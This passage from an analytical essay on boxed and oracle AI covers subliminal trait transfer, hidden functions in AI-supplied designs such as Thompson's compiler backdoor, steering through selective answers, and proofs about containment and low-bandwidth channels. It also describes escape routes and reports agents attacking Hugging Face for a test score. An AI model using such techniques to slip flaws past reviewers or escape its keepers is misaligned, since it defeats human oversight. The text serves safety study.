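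Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared origin is necessary. They used small models from the Pythia family and varied the initialisation and the order in which the models read their original training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student's preference beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
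|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialisation, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared origin is not necessary, since even the weakest of these effects was too common to be chance, but it makes the effect far larger. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after such long training that the students became worse at ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly summarizes the wider research, reporting that the effect is most consistent between models with a common origin but can cross between different models when the questions cover a broad range of topics.

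Researchers still disagree about how the numbers carry the trait. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns to shift its own activity the same way. Different models represent owls differently, so the same numbers have little effect on another model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the internal numbers of teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. It should have weakened the effect if the trait travelled through meaningful links between animals and numbers, so the result suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal.

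In some models, the frequency of each number is enough to transmit much of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, preserving only how often each number appeared. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but students from another model family acquired only 5% to 36%. Tang and colleagues also found the effect after training whole models without LoRA, which weakens Nief and colleagues' claim that it is a by-product of that method.

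The experiments suggest that rewriting may remove a hidden message, but keepers cannot rely on it or on inspection. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and tried several other checks, but none identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in the original study, and later work found that paraphrasing could do so too. But *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites research in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing, even when the text openly contradicted it. It also cites a case in which biases passed between model families through a dataset of concise answers, and none of the defences the researchers tried reliably detected them.

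The teacher did not have to intend any of this. The researchers gave it a preference and asked for numbers, and the preference affected which numbers it produced. This is closer to a side channel than a covert channel, and it hardly counts as an escape. But a keeper who finds no sign of a plot cannot rule out this kind of influence, because an AI that has never thought of smuggling anything out could still affect a later model trained on its answers.

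The amount of data needed is a practical limit. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, far more than an oracle would supply by answering a few questions a day. Tang and colleagues needed only a few hundred different texts in other experiments, but their student also had access to the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. Keepers who store only the finished answers do not pass on those probabilities.

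## Answers that do harm when people act on them

A harmful answer only requires readers to do what it openly suggests, such as building a machine, running a program or believing a forecast, whereas a hidden message requires someone who can decode it. *Oracle AGI*, an online forum discussion, contains both ideas. The person who started it imagined a helpful-looking message to the public with instructions hidden inside. Someone replied with the "air conditioner" argument, in which the AI supplies a schematic for a machine that is supposed to do one job but really does something for the AI. An engineer can build the machine from the schematic without learning what else it does.

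Answers can do harm in different ways. A design may have a function that its builders can't see, or a correct answer may have effects that nobody asked about. A long run of answers may also steer the people who rely on them, even if each answer seems reasonable.

### Designs with an unseen function

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could trick people with brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". The warning applies especially to what people would most want from an oracle, such as chips and machines they can't design themselves. Suppose an oracle designs a chip with billions of transistors, and a few thousand of them do nothing until the chip receives a particular number, then switch off a safeguard. The chip will pass every test that doesn't include that number.

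The best-known example in this debate comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people but has no equipment of its own. It emails designs to laboratories that make things to order, then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to assemble the deliveries. The result is a crude tool for making better tools, and the AI soon no longer needs people. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about a week. He stressed that he had made the story up, and he expected a smarter mind to find a better plan or a way around any step that people blocked.

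The AI in this story can send email, so it is not in a box. An oracle's keepers would have to place the orders themselves, believing they were making something else. They could refuse, but if they placed the orders, the AI wouldn't need to find a stranger to help it.

The story also assumes that the AI's designs work almost at once. New technology usually takes many rounds of trial and error, and a boxed AI would learn the results of each round only if its keepers reported them. Yudkowsky defended the assumption that an AI would have very great powers as a conservative engineering choice, because it exposes AI designs that are safe only while the AI is weak. That is a good reason to plan for the scenario, but not evidence that it is likely.

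### Thompson's compiler

Even a very careful inspection of what the AI gives its keepers can miss a hidden function. Ken Thompson showed this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described an attack on a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into binary code that a computer can run.

The C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to compile each new version. This allows a fact to remain in the compiler's binary after someone removes it from the source. Thompson's harmless example was the vertical tab, which is number 11 in the standard character code. He wanted programmers to be able to write it as "\v", but the old compiler didn't recognise that symbol, so he first had to put the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could replace the 11 with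 "\v". The number no longer appeared in the source, but every later compiler got it from the one before.

Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor:

- He added code that made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that it accepted a password of his choice as well as the correct one.
- He added more code that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both pieces of code into the new binary. This part was based on a self-reproducing program, one that prints an exact copy of its own source.
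- He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

Anyone who then read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. But the compiler would still insert the backdoor whenever somebody compiled the login program, and would pass this ability on to any new version of the compiler it compiled. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not completely create themselves. He could have attacked other programs that handle programs, or even microcode, the instructions built into a processor. He expected such flaws to be harder to find at each lower level, and a well-made one in microcode to be "almost impossible to detect".

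According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the backdoor attack inside his organisation. A colleague noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. While fixing the problem, the colleague rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and unknowingly removed the backdoor. The case shows that strange behaviour can reveal a hidden function, but the binary grew only because Thompson had made a mistake in the backdoor.

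There is also a deliberate way to look for such a backdoor, called diverse double-compiling. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions the method, which the note's writer set out in a doctoral dissertation. A second compiler from an independent source compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source again. If the suspect binary matches its source, the final file should be identical to that binary, bit for bit. The method works only if the second compiler does not contain the same backdoor.

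Thompson's attack relies on a corrupted tool, so an oracle that supplies only source code can't use it if the keepers compile that code with a compiler they already had. The oracle would have to hide the harmful function in the source itself, which is harder but possible. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent to a reader but misbehaved when it ran. Keepers who accept a finished program, a new compiler or a chip design from an oracle are more exposed, because they may have nothing independent to compare it with.

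### Correct answers with effects nobody asked about

An answer can also do harm when it is true and contains no trick. Suppose a government asks an oracle for the cheapest way to supply the country with electricity. The oracle recommends closing the power stations that stand idle for most of the year. Costs fall by the amount it predicted, but a few years later an unusually cold winter causes long blackouts. The government had asked about cost and hadn't mentioned reliability.

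Yudkowsky argues in *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay criticising the oracle idea, that strongly pursuing only some human values does not guarantee a good result overall. Bostrom called a related failure perverse instantiation. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) describe this as a system doing what it was told to do, but in an unexpected and bad way. One of their examples is a system that ends world hunger by killing people when they become hungry.

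In such a case, an oracle is safer than an AI that acts for itself, because the people who read the plan would reject it. They are much less likely to reject the electricity plan, whose bad effect depends on the weather in some future year.

Adding conditions to the question may help, but Burden and colleagues describe how this can fail. In Bostrom's example, people tell a system to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain that it has made a million, so it keeps counting and looks for more resources to count with. An oracle's keepers could instead ask it to list the side effects of its plan. But any large plan has thousands of effects, so the oracle must choose which to mention, and it can leave out the one that matters without saying anything false.

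The same electricity plan could come from an AI that never considered the weather or from one that wanted the blackouts. Even a perfect test of the answer's truth would not show the keepers which AI they had.

### A run of answers that steers decisions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that an oracle could influence human development even by repeatedly replying "undetermined". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also warns that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still steer development through the content of its answers.

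For example, suppose a research agency asks the oracle whether each of ten energy technologies will work. The oracle answers "yes" for one and "undetermined" for the other nine. Money and talented people go to the technology that got the "yes", and after 20 years the country depends on it. The oracle may have known that three of the others were better. Nobody can easily show that it lied, because an honest but cautious adviser might also have said "undetermined".

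This kind of steering is slow and unreliable. Other advisers will disagree with the oracle, and the agency may fund a doubtful technology anyway. The steering also requires an AI with an aim that extends over many years. In the forum discussion *What's the problem with Oracular AIs*, one participant argues that an oracle would not be deadly if its makers could make it myopic, meaning that it cares only about the answer it is giving now. A myopic AI would have no reason to care which technology the country uses in 20 years, but making an AI reliably myopic is a separate problem.

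Wiping the AI's memory between questions offers limited protection, because the AI can still push in the same direction each time. If it favours one technology, it will favour it again after each reset, since it reasons in the same way.

### Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it

Much of the disagreement about oracles depends on whether people can check answers they could not have found. They clearly can for some questions. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anybody can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If most useful questions are like this, keepers can get a great deal of help from an AI they don't trust, but if few are, they must either trust it or redo most of the work.

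**A formal proof** is the best case. It is written in a language precise enough for a fairly small program to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, however clever or hostile the author was. But the program checks only the theorem it is given, so people who state the wrong one may get a valid proof of something they didn't want. Thompson's attack is also a reason not to let the AI supply the proof checker or the compiler that builds it.

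**A bridge design** is harder to check, but engineers understand the physics well. They can calculate the loads, test a scale model and put heavy lorries on the finished bridge before it opens. These checks cover only the kinds of failure that engineers have thought of. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not understood how wind could make it twist. An AI might know of a similar effect that people have not yet discovered. Keepers could reduce this risk by asking for a conventional bridge made of familiar materials, but they would have less need of an oracle to design one.

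**A large program** is harder still to check, because it can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Even a program that takes only two 64-bit numbers as input has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. Thompson's login program would have passed any ordinary test, since a tester would have had to guess his password to notice anything. Keepers could shift formal verification to the AI by accepting only programs that come with a proof that a computer can check, but they would still have to write down everything the program must never do.

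**An economic policy** may be impossible to check before people adopt it. Its effects can take decades, and no one can observe the same country over the same period without the policy. Afterwards, economists may disagree about what the policy caused, and voters may disagree about whether the result was good. A pilot in one town helps, but some effects, such as a general rise in prices, appear only when the whole country takes part.

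In all these cases, the AI may be trying to get a flawed answer past the keepers' check. Suppose a review catches 999 of every 1,000 flawed designs from ordinary engineers. An AI that can predict the reviewers' behavior could search for a flaw they would miss and submit only a design that contains it. The review's record with honest mistakes would then be a poor guide to how well it would catch the AI's deliberate flaws. A complete proof check does not have this weakness, because an invalid proof cannot pass it.

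Keepers can also check a sample of the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve with enough time, then thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of the answers. The keepers should choose these at random after the AI has replied, so that it can't behave well only on the ones they will test. This gives a good estimate of how often answers are false. If one answer in 100 is false, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no false answers is about one in 23,000. But if the AI lies only once in 10,000 answers, the sample has about a 90% chance of missing every lie, and one bad answer may be enough to do harm. Sampling also can't reveal that true answers are steering people, since each would pass.

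The same paper proposes asking several different AIs the same question without letting them communicate. They could mislead the keepers only by all telling the same lie, which is unlikely if they have different goals and do not know one another's. This might let people check some answers they could not work out for themselves. The method does not protect against a true answer with harmful effects, because honest AIs would all give it.

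Checking an answer is therefore much easier than finding one when people can state exactly what they want and test for all of it. This advantage shrinks as the answer becomes more complicated or has more effects that the test doesn't cover, and it disappears for some policy questions. An oracle whose answers people can check could be very useful in mathematics and parts of engineering, but it would not be the adviser on every subject that many people imagine.

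### Checkable, reversible and specific questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised keepers to prefer questions whose answers they can check and whose consequences they can undo, and to make the questions specific. A specific question leaves the AI less choice. Thousands of plans could answer "How can we reduce traffic in this city?", but there are only three possible answers to "Which of these three timings for the lights at this junction gives the shortest average wait?" The keepers can test all three timings and go back to the old one if they dislike the result.

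Being able to reverse a decision is most useful when people can't check an answer before acting on it. If a new program misbehaves, they can reinstall the old one. But they have to notice the harm while they can still undo it, and the program may have sent out confidential data long before they remove it. Some decisions are reversible only in theory. A country that wanted to abandon an energy technology after 20 years would have to replace its power stations and retrain its engineers. People also can't forget a dangerous discovery. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, the AI would already have tools it could use without human help by the time anybody noticed the harm.

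The advice makes an oracle less useful, because many of the questions people most want answered are broad, and acting on the answers would have permanent effects. Few people would build a superintelligent AI for small tasks such as adjusting traffic lights. Keepers could divide a large problem into small, specific questions, but only if they understood it well enough. They would also need to check how the answers fit together, since a harmful function could be spread across several answers that are each harmless alone.

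Competition makes this drawback harder to accept. A participant in *What's the problem with Oracular AIs* argues that people who restrict their oracle's output will expect to lose to rivals who don't. Each relaxation, from short answers to conversation and then to direct control of a few machines, gives the oracle's owner more power. The participant thinks the temptation would be hard to resist even if only one person had such an AI. This argument may not hold everywhere. For example, a company that sells software has good commercial reasons to check it, and regulators already require checks on bridges.

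### Whether a harmful answer is an escape

A chip that secretly serves the AI counts as an escape in the broad sense used here, but the electricity plan counts as one only if the AI wanted the blackouts. The energy technologies are harder to classify, because the agency authorised every reply and wanted the replies to influence it, but did not agree to let the AI choose the country's future for its own purposes.

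Calling a harmful answer an escape doesn't change the harm, but it affects what the keepers look for. A laboratory that defines escape as a copy of the AI running elsewhere will watch its network and its doors. It could truthfully report no escapes while factories were making chips the AI had designed. If its definition includes harmful answers, the laboratory also needs people who can judge chips, bridges and economic plans, and it must track what happens after people use the answers.

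A broad definition of escape is hard to apply because it depends on what the AI intended, which the keepers may never find out. They can usually tell sooner that an answer did damage. It would be sensible to stop using the answer then and investigate, before deciding whether to call the event an escape.

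## The claim that any useful output channel is an attack surface

Hidden messages and harmful answers both leave the box through an output that the keepers allow. Some writers conclude that keepers cannot avoid this danger, because any output worth having also gives the AI a way to attack. In computer security terms, they are claiming that every useful output is part of the box's attack surface, the set of points where an adversary can act on a system. A system can have an attack surface without any attack succeeding, and much of the disagreement is about what the conclusion shows beyond the existence of that surface.

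### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested first creating advanced AIs in a simulated world, where they could do as they liked without acting directly on the real one. Ideally, the laws of the simulation would prevent the AIs from opening a way out. Their makers would watch them to see whether they were benign before deciding whether to give them access to our world.

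He then argued that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. At the very least, they must be able to observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has left the simulation.

This argument applies to any AI, however limited, but it shows only that information gets out. Chalmers needed further steps to conclude that the AI would get out too. The makers will presumably have some way to give the AIs more access, and they will be tempted to use it because many of the benefits depend on that access. An AI that can talk to them can promise to cure diseases and end poverty. Even without talking to them, an AI that has read human texts can work out how people think and behave in whatever way will lead its observers to release it.

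The makers would therefore also have to stop information from getting in. Chalmers doubted that they could do this completely, since an AI can learn about its makers from the design of its world. A superintelligence might even plan for the possibility that its world had a designer. Chalmers concluded that if such an AI wanted to escape from a virtual world, it almost certainly would.

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds, because he expected them to work better with early AIs. He advised makers to leave no exit in the simulation, avoid communicating with the AIs and give them as little information as possible. He also suggested running the AIs' minds separately from the simulated physics, so that an AI examining its simulated body would find no brain in it. This would make it harder for the AIs to reach and improve their own programs.

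The makers could leave the AIs in isolation if they turned out badly, or remove the barriers in stages if they turned out well, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the AIs to machines in the real world. Chalmers admitted that the method was not foolproof, but thought it almost certainly safer than giving an untested AI a physical body.

### Embodiment and the off switch

Some critics doubted that a boxed AI could escape at all. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, replied to Chalmers in the commentary *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. According to Chalmers's 2012 paper *The Singularity: A Reply*, Heylighen was concerned that AI would lack embodiment, which he considered crucial to human intelligence. If a mind needs a body and a rich environment to become intelligent, an AI sealed in a computer may never be clever enough to escape.

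Chalmers answered that developers could build in whatever was missing, either by giving the AI a robot body or by simulating its physical and cultural surroundings as well as its brain. This is a good answer to the claim that such an AI is impossible, but either addition would make boxing harder. A robot body would take the AI out of its virtual world, and a simulated culture rich enough to produce a human-level mind would teach it a lot about people.

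Language models have since become very capable without a body, by learning mostly from human texts. This is evidence against a strict form of Heylighen's view. It also means that today's AIs start with much of the knowledge about people that Chalmers wanted to withhold.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised a simpler objection after hearing Chalmers speak on the subject in New York. He wrote on the IEET website that the easiest way to stop the threat would be to unplug the machines running the virtual world, and he asked how a virtual intelligence could "leak" into our world at all.

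His question touches on the difference between leaking information and gaining influence. Chalmers's remark about observation establishes only that information leaks, and the step from there to influence depends on his claims about psychology.

Unplugging the machine can stop a boxed AI only after its keepers notice it misbehaving, and it does not undo what people have already learned from the AI or built with its help. Chalmers also objected on ethical grounds, writing in 2010 that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious, though nothing would stop the makers from slowing it down.

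Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls unplugging neither a scalable nor a logically tenable way to control advanced systems such as trading algorithms and self-driving cars. Those systems already act on the world, so his objection applies less to a boxed AI that answers questions.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was not sure he agreed with Yampolskiy that keepers should never release a boxed AI, even if they had reason to think it benign. Somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, he argued, and it would be better if the first one were benign. An off switch would not prevent somebody from building an unconfined AI either, since it stops only the machine it is connected to.

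Chalmers also wrote that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulations running unobserved and gather statistics at the end. Statistics are still an output, but they give the simulated minds far less influence than a live view would. This suggests that limiting the output can reduce the danger, even if it never eliminates it.

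### The argument in five premises

Chalmers wrote about simulated worlds, but a similar argument applies to any box with a useful output. It has five premises:

1. An output is useful only if it changes what somebody outside the box does or believes.
2. The AI settles which of the permitted outputs appears.
3. Some of the permitted outputs would lead to results that the keepers forbid.
4. The keepers cannot reliably tell these outputs from the others.
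5. The AI can find these outputs and has a reason to choose them.

If all five are true, the AI can use the permitted channel to bring about something its keepers have forbidden.

Useful output changes something, almost by definition. A box whose only output is a lamp that always shows green would be safe, but nobody would learn anything from it. Even an answer that confirms what the keepers already believed is useful only if it makes them more confident.

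The AI chooses the output, because people consult it for answers they don't know. If they knew the right answer, they could reject every other, but they would not need to ask. The AI's control can still be small, for example when the keepers accept only a canonical answer.

**Some permitted outputs are dangerous.** How plausible this is depends on how many outputs the keepers permit and what people will do with them. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts of 125 characters at eight bits each. Nobody could examine them all, and assuming that none could do harm would be rash. But if the AI may answer only "yes" or "no", the keepers can decide beforehand what they will do in each case. If the question is whether White can force a win in a certain chess position, they may reasonably conclude that neither answer leads to anything they forbid.

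**The keepers cannot tell which outputs are dangerous.** *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects recent evidence for this. It cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also showed that in some settings, filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable, meaning it would take impossibly long in the worst case. Other research cited in the paper found that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being watched. Thompson's compiler is an older example of output whose danger is hard to detect.

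The claim assumes that the AI can find dangerous outputs and has a reason to choose them. Babcock and colleagues expected almost any goal to supply such a reason, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face just to get a test score. But a myopic AI might not have one. An AI also has to predict how people will react to an output, and it may guess wrong if it knows little about them. Chalmers's advice to limit what the AIs learn depends on that ignorance making people harder to predict.

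The fourth premise is the weakest, because it is false for some useful outputs. Keepers can check a factorisation or a formal proof themselves. It would also be enough for them to recognise a useful number of safe outputs and throw away the rest, including some harmless ones. Most evidence for the premise concerns the much harder task of sorting all outputs into safe and dangerous.

The fifth premise may also be false for a particular AI, but this gives the keepers less protection. They box an AI because they don't know what it wants or how capable it is, so they can't assume it has no reason to attack.

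Designs for safer boxes usually try to make one or more of the premises false, for example by cutting the number of permitted answers.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that every useful output channel is an attack surface could mean that every such channel carries some risk or, more strongly, that none can be made safe enough to use.

The weak reading is easy to accept because it requires only that a useful output could do harm and that the keepers can't be certain the AI won't use it that way. The same is true of many ordinary systems. Criminals can attack a bank through its website, but banks keep their websites because they consider the losses acceptable.

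The strong reading requires the fourth and fifth premises to hold for every useful channel. It also requires the remaining risk to be always too high to accept. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how often people use the channel and what they get from it. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, keepers who asked ten questions a day for ten years would face a total risk of about 3.6%. Those who asked only 100 questions, perhaps to find treatments for the worst diseases, would face a risk of about one in 10,000. Reasonable people might refuse the longer programme but accept the shorter one. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the five premises alone cannot establish the strong reading.

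Chalmers moves from one reading to the other within a few paragraphs. His point about observation supports only the weak reading, but his claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape is much closer to the strong one. That claim rests on his assumption that such an AI could study human psychology and work out exactly which messages would persuade people to release it. His only evidence is a footnote about Yudkowsky's games, in which one person persuaded another. But Chalmers limits the claim to superintelligence, and his advice about early AIs would make little sense if he thought no box could be safe enough for any AI.

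Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a similar argument about controlling AI in general. He argues that people can hope for safer AI but not for 100% safe AI, which resembles the weak reading. He adds that anything less than 100% is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake, because there is "no such thing as partial safety". This treats every remaining risk as unacceptable, however small. But a box that reduced the chance of human extinction from 10% to 0.1% would be very valuable.

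Yampolskiy also deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He leaves easier cases for later work and says that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations. So his conclusion doesn't show that a box would fail to hold a weaker AI.

In the same paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible". People may mean that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated assumptions, or only that they can't see any way to do it. Chalmers's claim about superintelligence is the second kind. The best-known attempt at a proof comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute.

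### How the halting problem becomes the containment problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues presented the proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) and revised it for a journal under the same title (2021). The proof starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell which will happen for every program and input.

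A short version of the proof starts by assuming that someone has written such a program, called Checker. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Checker predicts that the program would stop and stopping if Checker predicts that it would run forever. If the programmer gives Contrary its own text, whatever Checker predicts will be wrong, so Checker can't exist.

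Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on its result. To contain it perfectly, keepers would need a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. They would block the run if the test reported harm and allow it otherwise. The proof shows that no such test can exist:

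- Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
- Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*. If *T* ever finishes, HaltHarm then carries out HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people.
- *T* does no harm itself, so HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
- Apply the Harm test to HaltHarm. If it reports harm, *T* stops on *I*. If it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
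- This works for every *T* and *I*, so the Harm test would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a computer can run and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no single procedure can solve every case of the containment problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden act if it finds one. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if the conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture. In Pérez-Acle's tests, which ran for up to a million steps, the program did nothing forbidden.

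### What the proof leaves open

The proof leaves some programs predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. At the time of their paper, the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No single method works for machines of every size, but people can solve particular cases.

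Even if the proof holds, keepers can still refuse any program they are unsure about. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if its keepers can block it whenever they have reason to predict harm and allow it otherwise. This definition excludes containment by keepers who sometimes block harmless runs out of caution. But a keeper who refuses to run the Goldbach program is safe from it, whether or not the conjecture is true. A keeper who refused every program would also be safe, but would get no use from the AI. Keepers could instead run only programs that come with a checkable proof of safety.

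Pérez-Acle shows that this caution means rejecting some safe programs, because any reliable set of rules *n* bits long will leave out a safe program about *n* bits long. Keepers can therefore keep improving their rules but never complete them. He also proves that a gatekeeper that doesn't have to judge every program can still have a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Keepers can accept an incomplete list if it includes enough of the programs they want to run.

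Keepers can confirm that a program has broken a simple prohibition by watching it, though watching can never show that it will always obey. A rule against leaking a secret is harder to check. Pérez-Acle imagines giving a program one of two secret memos and requiring it to publish the same report in either case. If one report is longer than the other so far, the program may have leaked which memo it received, or it may still be writing the shorter one. No method can confirm every such leak or clear every honest program.

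The Harm test has to predict whether a program will carry out HarmHumans. A box can work without that prediction because it is meant to make HarmHumans unavailable. A program's commands to a missile have no effect if its computer has no connection to the missile. The proof itself relies on this kind of isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that *T* can't harm anyone because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, is isolated from the outside world. Real computers have flaws and give off signals, but the halting problem doesn't determine whether engineers can control these well enough.

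The permitted channel is harder to deal with. If some sentence would lead people to do serious harm, an AI that can print it still has a kind of HarmHumans. The keepers then have to judge the AI's outputs, as the fourth premise supposes. But they can read a finished sentence without predicting everything the AI might do, and they can discard it if they have doubts.

The proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, keepers could therefore find out which will happen by waiting long enough, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so waiting is hopeless in practice. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026)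 similarly concludes that checking the safety of a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but can be intractable in the worst case.

A time limit helps in a similar way, because if the keepers will switch the AI off after an hour, they need to know only what it will do in that hour. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a test that is always right must take about as long as running the program for the whole period. The keepers would then need to run the program somewhere it could do no harm, so they would need a box to carry out the test.

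Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such hard cases are rare unless somebody deliberately constructs them. This is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a boxed AI, which might write a difficult program on purpose. Keepers could respond by rejecting any program they can't understand.

Another part of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper relies on Rice's theorem. They take the theorem to mean that if some programs have a property and others lack it, no general test can tell which programs have it, and they include harming people among these properties. Fox argues that the theorem does not apply in general to the traits of machines, such as being contained or moral, so it isn't necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them. This objection alone does not refute the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

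Alfonseca and colleagues weakened their conclusion between the two versions. In 2016 they argued that containment is "in principle, impossible". In 2021 they made the claim about "total containment" and added that keepers might use approximate tests, whose error rate could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero. That supports the weak reading, though the title still suggests the strong one.

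Großmann makes a similar leap when he cites the 2021 proof to help argue that monitoring "cannot reliably detect harm". A test can be reliable in the ordinary sense if it is nearly always right about the programs people actually run. He is more careful about related results on verifying AI systems, saying that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are still confident that their smartphones will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do rather than on the halting problem, which also applies to smartphone apps.

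## Narrower channels, safer questions and restricted knowledge

An AI can use a permitted channel to attack its keepers only if all five premises hold, so the keepers need to make just one of them false. They can do this by asking only questions whose answers they can check. For other questions, most proposals either narrow the channel or change the AI, by keeping it ignorant or giving it nothing to gain from an attack.

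### Three answers and multiple choice

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Yampolskiy proposed a similar limit, in which the AI answers multiple-choice questions. Both limits target the premise that some permitted outputs would lead to results the keepers forbid. When there are only a handful of possible answers, the keepers can consider each one.

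The most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted answers:

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Bits in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | 158 |
| Multiple choice with five options | 5 | 2.32 | 232 |
| Probability to the nearest tenth | 11 | 3.46 | 346 |
| Probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 9.97 | 997 |

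A hundred three-way answers can carry no more than about 20 characters of ordinary text. A probability given to three decimal places, such as 0.637, carries about six times as much as one three-way answer. Its last two digits account for about two thirds of that capacity but rarely affect a decision, so gatekeepers lose little by rounding it to one decimal place.

The limit works only if the keepers count everything the AI controls. If the AI may reply at any second within a minute, its choice of second can carry 5.9 bits, nearly four times as much as a three-way answer. At 100 questions a day, three-way answers alone could add up to about 58,000 bits in a year, or two to three pages of text.

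*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can transmit only a limited amount of information. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that even under pessimistic assumptions it would not manipulate its users into releasing it, and that it would still have an incentive to give helpful answers.

A narrow channel also gives the AI less choice of wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase its answer to make it come true. An oracle limited to three answers can't choose its phrasing, but one of the three may still be self-fulfilling. If the keepers ask whether a bank will fail this year and publish the reply, a "yes" could frighten customers into withdrawing their savings and cause the failure.

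### Resetting the oracle after each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle after every answer. The AI then has a harder time finding harmful outputs, because it can't remember how its keepers reacted to earlier answers. It also has a harder time sending a long message in pieces, because it forgets which pieces it has already sent.

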